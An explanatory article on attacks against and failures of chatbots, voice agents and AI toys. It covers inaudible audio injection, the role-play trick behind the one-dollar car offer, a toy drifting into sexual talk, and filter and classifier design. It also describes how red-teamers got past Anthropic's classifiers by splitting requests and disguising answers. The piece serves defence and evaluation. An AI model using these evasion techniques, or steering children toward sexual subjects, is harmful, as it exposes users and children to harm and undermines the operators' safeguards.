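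Microsoft told IEEE Spectrum, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the study tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions" and that developers can add more layers of protection when they build a product. Mistral didn't respond. Microsoft is right about the scope of the study. Chen and colleagues say they tested models and a few simple voice agents, not phones or smart speakers. But Microsoft's statement doesn't identify a layer that would stop this attack, and a filter that checks transcripts probably wouldn't.

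The researchers gave the models audio files directly, so the results apply best to an assistant that processes recordings from other people. The experiments didn't test the scenario that opens Futurism's article, in which a video playing in the background hijacks a smart speaker.

### From the laboratory to a noisy room

Sound that travels through the air reaches a smart speaker mixed with echoes, conversation and household noise, and the microphone distorts it further, so a finely adjusted signal may not survive. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland tried to make a signal that would survive. They had full access to the weights of Qwen2-Audio, an open model.

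When the researchers fed their noise directly to the model, it produced their chosen sentence in all ten runs of every test. One of the sentences was a request to delete calendar events, but the model only wrote the request, and no calendar was connected. The researchers say their test left out the wake-word detection and password checks that a real product might have. They then prepared the noise to withstand background sounds and shifts in timing, and report that the attack can also work when a loudspeaker plays the noise across a room.

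Accent and storytelling don't depend on such fine adjustments. They are features of ordinary speech, which a smart speaker's microphone is designed to pick up, so jailbreaks that use them will probably survive background noise better. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test closed models. An operator could run these tests by playing the recordings to its own product in real kitchens and cars. A jailbreaker can also move closer to the microphone to be heard over the noise.

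A bystander can use sound to attack a model even when its weights are secret. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers whose sound overlaps with the user's own request and who have no access to the model's weights or system prompt. Some of the sounds are inaudible, while others are audible but hard for a person to understand. On Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, one of 11 models tested, the attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time on average.

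That figure comes from a sandbox, an isolated test environment in which the model could call imitation tools. Liu and colleagues caution that a real product wouldn't necessarily carry out the same actions. They also tested selected attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, and varied the distance and angle of the sound in physical tests. They found that the attacks could still work, but describe this as case evidence specific to the devices and rooms they used. These tests are better evidence about household products than tests that feed a file to an open model, but they don't provide a success rate for Alexa+ or Gemini for Home.

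The attacks differ in who could carry them out. Almost anyone can jailbreak a model by telling it a story, and someone with a speech synthesiser can try twenty voices. AudioHijack requires expertise, suitable model weights and at least half an hour of computing on powerful processors, but the attacker can reuse the recording on many people. A bystander has to get sound to the microphone while the assistant is listening. An assistant that reopens its microphone after each question, as Gemini does, gives the bystander more chances to do this.

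When an operator builds on an open audio-language model, attackers can also practise on their own copy of it. Outsiders can't tell whether this applies to Fortnite's characters, because Epic Games hasn't named the models behind them.

Liu and colleagues propose a defence against bystanders that separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the instructions come from one speaker. It doesn't need a stored sample of the owner's voice, so guests could still use the device. It detected up to 96% of attacks in their tests but raised more false alarms where many people were talking at once, as might happen in a family kitchen.

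## Shop, restaurant and toy chatbots: which failures were attacks

In the best-known failures of shop and restaurant chatbots, a customer talked to the product and it replied with something absurd, rude or wrong. None of these failures involved hidden sounds or messages from strangers. They have three different causes, though news reports often treat them as one phenomenon.

An attack is a user's deliberate attempt to make the product misbehave. Drift happens when an ordinary conversation gradually leads the model to bad output that the user wasn't trying to get. An error is a wrong answer to an ordinary request.

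A failure was an attack if the user was trying to get the bad output. If he wasn't, the next step is to repeat his last question in a new conversation, preferably several times because the answers vary. If the new answers are also bad, the product has an error. If they are fine, the failure was probably drift, meaning that the earlier conversation caused it. An operator can run this test from its logs, but outsiders usually have to judge from the messages the user published.

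The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. An operator can make many attacks pointless by limiting what the chatbot can commit the company to, and can reduce drift by keeping conversations short. Neither measure fixes a chatbot that misstates the refund rule to every customer who asks.

### A car for a dollar

In December 2023, people discovered that the sales chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, ran on ChatGPT. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* reported that it helped with programming and recommended Fords. According to The Decoder, a user named Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager and told the chatbot what deal to offer. He got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, including a weekend at a resort. Another user, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar.

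Both men steered the chatbot on purpose, so these were attacks. Bakke's became famous, but Fraser's could have caused more trouble. A dealer might well offer a Trax for $17,300, so an employee who read the conversation later could have mistaken it for a real agreement.

Fullpath, which built the chatbot, said people tried to hack it more than 3,000 times over one weekend, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*. The company claimed to have "thwarted every attempt". It seems to have meant attempts to get at the dealership's data, since Bakke had got what he wanted. Fullpath also released an update that identifies and bans pranksters. The Autopian's writer then asked another dealer's chatbot for a one-dollar Chevrolet Blazer, and it refused. Motor1 also failed with Ford dealers' chatbots in *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI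 Chatbots*. By then the trick had been in the news, so these refusals don't show how the chatbots would handle a new one.

Ordinary software could have made the attack harmless. If the website had taken every price from the dealer's stock list and made clear that only an employee could agree to a sale, the model could still have written "one dollar", but customers would have had no reason to treat it as an offer. The dealership removed the chatbot instead.

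### DPD's error and its customer's revenge

The January 2024 incident at the parcel company DPD began when its chatbot failed to help Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, find a missing parcel. According to Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024), the chatbot couldn't tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a human or give him a phone number.

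Beauchamp then started to amuse himself. He asked for a poem about a chatbot that couldn't do anything, and the model wrote one about a useless chatbot named DPD, though he hadn't asked for a poem about the company, according to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. He also got the chatbot to swear. Fortune (2024) quotes its promise to be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing", an example of an instruction to be helpful overriding an expectation of good manners. He then asked it to exaggerate its hatred of DPD, and it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. One of the posts about it had 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

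DPD disabled the AI part of its chat and blamed an error after a system update the day before. The machine-written summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), accordingly describes a malfunction. But Beauchamp's screenshots show him asking the chatbot for abusive replies. Both accounts may be true, because the update could have removed an instruction or filter that used to prevent such replies. DPD didn't explain what the update had changed. A researcher who counted attacks using the monitor's description would miss this one.

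The poem is harder to classify. Beauchamp was playing a deliberate prank and wanted a joke about a chatbot, but the insult to DPD, the chatbot's operator, came from the model and looks like a small case of drift. The model may have added it because the complaints about DPD were still in the conversation.

A list of forbidden words would have stopped the swearing but not the poem, which contained nothing obscene. Giving Beauchamp a phone number might have prevented both, since he turned to mischief only after the chatbot had failed to help him.

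### Air Canada's wrong answer

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information without being attacked. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

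British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another.

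The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision but calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, though people often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have written the incorrect sentence. The tribunal's reasoning applies whether an employee or a language model wrote it.

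This was a plain error. A polite paragraph about refunds contains nothing that an abuse filter would detect, but routinely comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's published rules could have found the mistake before Moffatt did.

The requirement of reasonable reliance also shows why it can matter legally whether a failure was an attack. Moffatt believed the chatbot and had good reason to, but someone who manipulated a chatbot into offering him a car for a dollar would struggle to claim that he reasonably relied on the offer. This doesn't settle how a Californian court would have ruled on the Tahoe offer, which raises questions of contract law, but it suggests that an operator faces less legal risk from pranksters than from customers who trust its chatbot.

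### Eighteen thousand cups of water

Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, has used a voice system to take orders at more than 500 drive-throughs. In August 2025, videos of the system's failures spread online.

One Taco Bell drive-through customer asked the AI for 18,000 cups of water. *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* (Ha, 2025) reported that people placed such orders to get past the AI and reach a human server. It is unclear how the system responded. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reported that the customer seemingly crashed it, while Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) described it as dutifully processing such orders. Either way, the customer acted deliberately, but he wanted a human to serve him, and a crash that brought an employee to the microphone would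 have achieved that.

eWeek's *Taco Bell Scales Back AI Plans as Drive-Through Tech Faces Problems* describes the other video, in which a man ordered a soda and the system kept asking what he would like to drink with it. He was ordering normally, so this was an error.

Fixing these two failures doesn't require a better language model. A program that checks quantities could send any order for more than, say, fifty of one item to an employee. The same program could record that the order already includes a drink and stop the model from asking the customer to choose another. An easy way to reach a person would also remove the motive for the water trick, and might have removed the DPD customer's motive too.

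Taco Bell advised its restaurants to monitor the system and to pair it with staff at busy times. Its technology chief, Dane Mathews, admitted to the Wall Street Journal that it sometimes let him down. The videos don't show how often it fails. United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction* puts the number of orders it had handled at two million. A handful of popular clips could have come from an error rate of one order in a hundred, which would mean 20,000 failed orders, or one in 100,000, which would mean twenty.

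### The bear that raised new subjects

In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys with chatbots inside. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes four toys the group bought: Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and Robot MINI, which couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test.

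The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

In the short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence, though Kumma usually gave some information before changing the subject. Grok answered few of the questions about dangerous objects. Miko 3 told the supposed five-year-old where to look for matches and plastic bags. Kumma said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be, but also advised the child to ask an adult. A small child can ask where the matches are without wanting to misuse the toy, so these answers were errors.

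Miko 3 also sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game meant for players 17 and over, and began to talk about the game. The failure was in speech recognition, so safety training for the language model would not have corrected it.

The toys differed more clearly in the longer conversations. Grok stayed within its limits, refusing to discuss weapons even when a researcher pretended to be a Norse warrior. Kumma, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in detail. In one conversation, a researcher moved from a children's cartoon to activities for a date and then mentioned "kink". The bear explained the subject and asked which kind the user would find most fun. In conversations of up to an hour, it introduced sexual ideas that nobody had mentioned.

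Adults looking for failures brought up sex first, and in one conversation they kept asking about it. To that extent, they were attacking the toy. But the toy also suggested new subjects without being asked, and that part was drift. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to use the word "kink". A child might still repeat a word heard from an older brother without knowing what it means, and the bear's follow-up questions could then keep the subject going.

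OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Toy makers have a commercial reason to prolong conversations. All three toys encouraged the user to continue, and Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving when they said they had to. Miko 3 was hard to lead astray gradually, though, because it normally forgot each remark before the next, which also made it a dull companion. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, it couldn't tell him.

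The report doesn't give the number of conversations or the share that went wrong, and the researchers call the replies a sample. Their tests show that the failures can happen, and the differences between the toys suggest that a manufacturer can do better than FoloToy did. A parent can't learn from the tests how likely a failure is in an afternoon of play.

#### What FoloToy and OpenAI did

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. PIRG says FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys, and Combs (2025) says it made changes after an internal safety audit. By December Kumma was back on sale. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the consumer group tested it again and that it no longer taught children to light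 matches or talked about kinks, both failures FoloToy already knew about.

OpenAI's suspension could solve only part of the problem. Kumma let its owner choose among several companies' models, and it was running on one from Mistral when it gave its detailed explanation of how to light a match. OpenAI had also told the researchers that children under 13 may not use its models. Yet Curio, which sells its rocket for children as young as three, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information.

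Vanniall's test of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in November 2026 also combined attack and drift. Renaming the character was an attack, while the gradual move from small talk to sex looks more like drift. But Samantha Cole got a similar result with only a few prompts, so limiting the length of conversations would have been a poor defence.

### What a failure costs

The worst that happened to DPD was a day of mockery. Other operators have more to lose, or their customers do.

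| Product | Typical failure | Who bears the cost | When somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel company's chatbot | Swearing, insults to the company | The company, in embarrassment | As soon as the customer posts it |
| Car dealer's chatbot | An absurd offer | The dealer, in embarrassment and perhaps a dispute over the price | As soon as the customer posts it |
| Airline's chatbot | A wrong rule about refunds | The customer, then the airline if it is held liable | When the airline refuses the refund |
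| Restaurant's voice ordering | A wrong or impossible order | Customers and staff, in delay and wasted food | Usually before the customer drives away |
| Talking toy | Dangerous advice or sexual conversation | The child | Perhaps never, if no adult is listening |

Suppose each product had two million conversations and failed in one out of every 10,000, or 200 in total. If a restaurant spent $10 correcting each order, it would spend $2,000, which is probably a fair price for the labour it saved. If an airline had to pay each misled customer what Moffatt received, it would owe about C$162,000. It might accept that too, though the customers would have good reason to object. With the toy, 200 children would hear something that could hurt or disturb them, and the manufacturer couldn't undo that with a refund.

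To expect no more than one failure in two million conversations, the toymaker would need a failure rate 200 times lower. Proving this would be harder still, because testers who hold n independent conversations without a failure can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. They would need about six million conversations without a failure to show a rate below one in two million, and they would have to start again whenever the company changed the model. A short test by a few researchers can find a serious fault, but it can't show that a toy is safe.

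Some operators also have a better excuse than others when a user attacks their chatbot. A dealership can reasonably blame a man who tricks its chatbot, since he knows what he is doing and suffers no harm. A toymaker can't reasonably blame a ten-year-old who gets a toy bear to talk about sex, because the attack harms the child who carries it out.

### California's rules for companions and toys

California has the most specific law on these products. Its Senate Bill 243, enacted on 13 October 2025 and now in force, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must maintain and publish details of a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must also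 tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the remedies in a civil suit are a court order, legal costs, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The definition excludes certain customer service tools, so the law wouldn't have helped Moffatt or affected DPD. It also excludes voice assistants that don't form relationships, and video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or sex. It is unclear whether the video game exception covers a character that is instructed to avoid other subjects but that players can persuade to discuss them, as they did with Darth Vader in Fortnite.

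On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. Senate Bill 1119, or Adam's Law, requires operators of companion chatbots to commission independent child safety audits, assess risks every year and notify parents when children turn off safety settings, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

Senate Bill 867 goes further and bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031. In early December 2026, *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) still described the pause in sales as upcoming. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that filters, parental controls and time limits do not exempt a toy from the ban. Violations carry the same civil liability as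 violations of the 2025 law. If a court counted each toy sold as a violation, the minimum award per toy would be about ten times the $99 price of a Kumma.

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted time to write safety rules before more such toys reached children, and his office's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe* cites findings about sex, matches and knives much like those from the Kumma tests. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the ban could cover playful tutoring products and only postpones the question of how to make toys safe. It was criticizing a version that covered children under 18, and lowering the age to 16 answers only a little of the criticism. The objection about postponement still stands, because the legislature will face the same question in 2031 unless someone works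 out a standard by then. New York lawmakers have proposed their own five-year moratorium, which had not become law when the National Law Review described it in September.

The Californian ban depends on whether a toy can sustain a relationship, a criterion that is sensible for addressing drift but poorly suited to errors. A manufacturer could try to avoid the ban by removing the toy's memory. Miko 3 forgot most of what the researchers said to it but still told a supposed five-year-old to look for matches in the kitchen drawer.

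## How filters work and what they cost

Few toymakers or game studios can retrain the model they rent, but any of them can add a filter to it. The filter may be a list of words or a second model.

### From word lists to classifiers

A word list is the simplest kind of filter. The software first ignores details such as capital letters and spaces, so that spreading out the letters of a forbidden word doesn't hide it. It then compares the text with the list and blocks or masks any match. This takes almost no time, and the operator can see afterwards which entry caused a block. A list catches only the words someone has put on it, and Epic's filters for Darth Vader missed one of the most common swear words in English.

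Lists also block innocent text. In 2025 and 2026, three rival companies' chat filters censored the title of Arc Raiders, a shooting game. Insider Gaming (2025) described a video in which EA's chat displayed the names of Call of Duty, Fortnite and other games but not Arc Raiders. In October 2025, the filter in a test version of Activision's Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 also blocked the title. It allowed "Arc" and "Raiders" separately but not together, according to TweakTown's *Activision censored 'Arc Raiders' from the Call of Duty Black Ops 7*. Activision told Taylor-Hill, in *Activision's Ban on 'ARC Raiders' in Black Ops 7 Explained*, that its list contained "Arc" as an alternative form of an inappropriate word and that pairing it with "Raiders" set off the filter.

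PC Gamer's *Marathon briefly censors 'Arc Raiders' in chat* reported the same fault in Bungie's game Marathon in February 2026. The filter replaced the title with # signs even when a player typed the letters far apart, and it also blocked "Raiders" alone. Bungie soon fixed it without explaining the cause. PC Gamer's writer suspected that large companies use similar filtering systems and databases, which is more plausible than jealousy of a competitor.

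These filters checked messages between players, but a talking character using the same list would also have been unable to discuss the game. Blocking "Arc" may have caused no trouble until the word appeared in the title of a popular game. Operators therefore have to update their lists when innocent language changes, as well as when people invent new insults.

A trained classifier evaluates whole passages instead of matching words. Developers give it many examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and it learns to score how likely new text is to be unacceptable. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it.

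An input classifier checks the user's words first, so it can stop an attack before the main model produces any output or makes a tool call. But it has to predict what the model would say. The player who got a slur from Vader seems to have asked about British slang for cigarettes, and an input classifier would have had little basis for blocking that question.

An output classifier checks the reply, where the slur was visible. If it checks only the reply, it can miss harm that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, all of them" looks harmless on its own, but it is harmful if a child has just asked whether her classmates deserve to die. Some classifiers therefore check the question and reply together, which requires processing more text.

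An output classifier can also score a reply while the model is still writing it, checking after each token or sentence and stopping the model as soon as the score passes the threshold. Developers call this streaming moderation, and it matters most for voice products.

### Recall and false positives

Two rates describe how well a filter does on a given set of conversations:

recall = unacceptable turns blocked / all unacceptable turns

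false positive rate = acceptable turns blocked / all acceptable turns

Suppose a popular character handles 10 million turns a day, 10,000 of which would draw an unacceptable reply. The operator buys a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Turns per day | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable reply | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable reply | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
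| Total | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 109,400 blocks are correct, which is under 9%. The filter wrongly blocks just 1% of acceptable turns, but there are 999 times as many acceptable turns as unacceptable ones. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of its blocks to be correct.

This is the base-rate problem, which *SITO* (2026), an outside audit of a commercial safety filter, traces to research on detecting computer intrusions. How much it matters depends on what happens after a block. If Vader just changes the subject, he will do so needlessly about ten and a half times for each unacceptable reply the filter prevents, and most companies would accept that. If each block sends the conversation to a human moderator, more than nine in ten of the cases she reviews will be false alarms. An operator that banned players after a single block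 would mostly be banning innocent people.

Players would also notice the filter's mistakes. If the errors are independent, someone who exchanges fifty harmless turns with the character in an evening has about a 39% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

The operator can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but the filter will then miss more. *ExpGuard* (2026) measured this trade-off for several classifiers on questions and answers from specialised fields. Aegis-Guard-D, a classifier from 2024, had a recall of 54% to 78% on different parts of the test when its threshold allowed 5% false positives, and 18% to 53% when it allowed 1%. The filter in the example, with 95% recall at the same false positive rate, is therefore much better than some that have been available to operators.

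### Checking words before anyone hears them

A voice assistant can't take back a word that someone has heard, whereas a chat program can delete a bad message, perhaps before the user has read it, so the safest approach is to finish every check before the voice begins. OpenAI's *streaming output*, a page in its filtering software's documentation, describes this as the default and warns that the faster setting may briefly show users forbidden content. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a compromise in which the filter holds back one or more pieces of a reply, checks them, and then releases them.

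The delay depends on how much text the filter holds. If the model generates 40 words a second and each check takes 0.2 seconds, holding a 12-word sentence delays the voice by

12 / 40 + 0.2 = 0.5 seconds,

and holding a 60-word reply delays it by

60 / 40 + 0.2 = 1.7 seconds.

People usually wait only a second or two for a spoken answer, and recognising the user's speech and synthesising the reply take up some of that time. A filter delay of half a second is therefore tolerable, but 1.7 seconds may not be.

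Checking each sentence separately is quicker, but it can miss a meaning that builds across sentences. A space villain might announce that one species of vermin still infests the galaxy, which is ordinary dialogue for him. If his next sentence names the player's nationality, the two together are a racist insult, but the filter may pass both. A filter that rereads the whole reply so far can recognise the insult, but the player will already have heard the first half.

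In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of the second sort. It releases each sentence only after checking it together with all the preceding text, while the main model writes the next one. They compared it with other filters on several collections of unsafe replies. The results below are for BeaverTails, a public collection they hadn't made.

| Filter | Unsafe replies flagged after 1 sentence | After 2 | After 4 | After 6 | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
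|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 76% | 84% | 90% | 93% | 7.9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78% | 83% | 89% | 93% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 78% | 88% | 93% | 24.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 47% | 56% | 69% | 79% | 6.4% |

Every filter caught more unsafe replies when it had more of the text. GPT-5.5 improved even more on another collection, WildGuardTest, where it flagged 23% of the unsafe replies after one sentence and 73% after six. A late detection is not always a failure, because a reply may start innocently and become harmful only in its fourth sentence. But a filter that needs six sentences to recognise a harmful reply will often let some of the harmful text through.

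The last column counts a safe reply as a false positive if the filter flags it at any point, so each extra check adds another chance of a false positive. If five checks each had an independent 1% chance of one, the filter would cut off 4.9% of harmless five-sentence replies. Real checks of the same reply overlap, so their errors usually won't be independent. An operator should still ask for the false positive rate per reply instead of per check.

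Some developers train classifiers for unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes that ordinary classifiers tend to stop harmful replies late because they judge complete replies better than partial ones. It trains a classifier on 29,000 exchanges with labels for individual tokens. StreamGuard, the classifier in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates how harmful the likely continuations are instead of waiting for a violation to appear. It intervened in time more often than a comparable classifier that looked for the point where harm begins. Forecasting may work less well for an AI character who is a villain, because many of a villain's sentences start as if they will become unacceptable.

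One advantage of speech over text on a screen is that it's slow. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence takes nearly five seconds to say. In the example above, the voice starts after 0.5 seconds, and the filter could finish checking the whole 60-word reply after 1.7 seconds, while the character is still on his first sentence. An operator could therefore release the first sentence after a quick check and hold the rest until the filter has checked the whole reply, so that only the first sentence goes out without the full context.

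OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes software that, by default, checks the transcript of the model's speech every 100 characters during the reply. OpenAI says this "often" cuts off unsafe output before the user hears it, again because speaking usually takes longer than producing the transcript. But the software doesn't hold back the audio while it checks, so the user could hear a swear word at the very start of a reply before the first check finishes.

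Checking what the user says is harder in a product that turns sound directly into sound. OpenAI warns that the transcript of the user's speech can arrive after the model has started to reply, and that it only roughly shows how the model interpreted the audio. The transcript also leaves out the tones and noises that some audio attacks depend on. Developers can turn off the automatic reply and check the user's words first, but this adds further delay. OpenAI suggests the chained design instead for customer support and work that needs approval.

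Text that passes a written check may still sound like a slur when the synthesiser speaks it, like the prank name that Vader fell for. A filter can check for this by converting the reply into the sounds the voice will make and comparing them with the sounds of forbidden words. This would create new false positives, especially among surnames and place names, because many ordinary words sound like rude ones. The operator would also have to redo the comparison for each voice and accent it offers.

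### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence that filters can work comes from Anthropic, which developed them to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a set of written rules on what to allow and forbid. Under the rules on chemical weapons, the model may list common medicines or explain school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire, purify or mass-produce restricted chemicals.

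A language model without safety training then wrote some questions and answers that the rules allow and others that they forbid. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and putting them into known jailbreaks. They also added a large amount of ordinary harmless text. They trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the reply and estimates after every token whether the finished reply will be harmful. If the rules change, the researchers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

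Anthropic tested an early version by red teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some extracted harmful information.

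The early version also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second version for everyday use and tested it automatically on jailbreaks it hadn't been trained on. Claude refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and they increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The second version's refusal rate was tolerable, but the 3,000 hours of testing had been done only on the early version.

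One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Reading 128 tokens aloud would take more than half a minute, so a voice product with an excellent classifier can still say most of a reply that the classifier rejected.

#### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that further red teaming had got through the older design. Four attacks obtained answers to all eight questions in a new test, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers split requests into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier, or got the model to disguise its answers so that the output classifier couldn't interpret them without the question.

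Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the reply together with the question. This was safer but took 50% more computing. They offset the increase by checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little computing checks everything, and a more demanding one checks only what the first flags. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little extra computing time but doesn't block anybody.

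In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses the numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its reply. If ψ stands for those numbers, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In an example with open models, a probe needed about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needed about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where the system combined its score with that of the separate classifier. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

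| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100%) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and reply | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The newest design would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older one still added about 24%. The refusal rate improved less than a comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The newest design's rate of 0.050% comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the classifiers silently on real conversations.

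The evidence that the newest design is also the safest is weaker. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found no universal jailbreak. If the newest design were only as good as the two-stage version without a probe, they would have expected to find one or two, so the difference could easily be luck. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for that two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. All the results come from Anthropic's own researchers, although the attackers had money to gain and could change their methods as they went.

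### Why a narrow danger is easier to filter

Anthropic's classifiers had an easier task than a filter for "anything unsuitable for this brand and audience". Experts can list the steps of making a chemical weapon, and the list is the same for every user. A filter for Darth Vader can't rely on such a list, because whether one of his threats is acceptable depends on its target. A character in a toddler's toy would need different rules.

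Harmless conversation with a chatbot is also further from the forbidden kind than a villain character's acceptable lines are from his unacceptable ones. Hardly anyone comes close to asking a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical, so a strict classifier can still refuse only one request in 2,000. An equally strict filter for the villain would block many acceptable lines, since they may differ from unacceptable ones by a single noun.

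The attackers also need different things. Someone trying to make a weapon needs many long, accurate answers, and disguising them makes the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on difficult science questions, but only 32% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises. A streamer who wants a character to swear needs only one sentence and doesn't mind if the character becomes less competent. An attack that works on one question in eight fails as a universal jailbreak, but it would be all the streamer needs.

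The length of the harmful text also affects filter design. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that it wouldn't react to one odd word. That is sensible for a page of laboratory instructions, but it could miss a slur, which may be only one or two tokens long. An operator is better off catching slurs with a word list and using classifiers for narrower dangers it can define, such as sexual conversation in a toy. Training labels can't fully settle what is "unsuitable for the brand", because that is partly a matter of taste.

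### How the available filters compare

Anthropic puts these classifiers around its own models and doesn't sell them separately, so most operators have to choose something else. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 alternatives from 17 developers. Some are specialised filters, and the others are general language models asked to judge whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters. The table lists some of the leading systems for each task.

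| Filter | What it looks for | Caught | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Harmful requests | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
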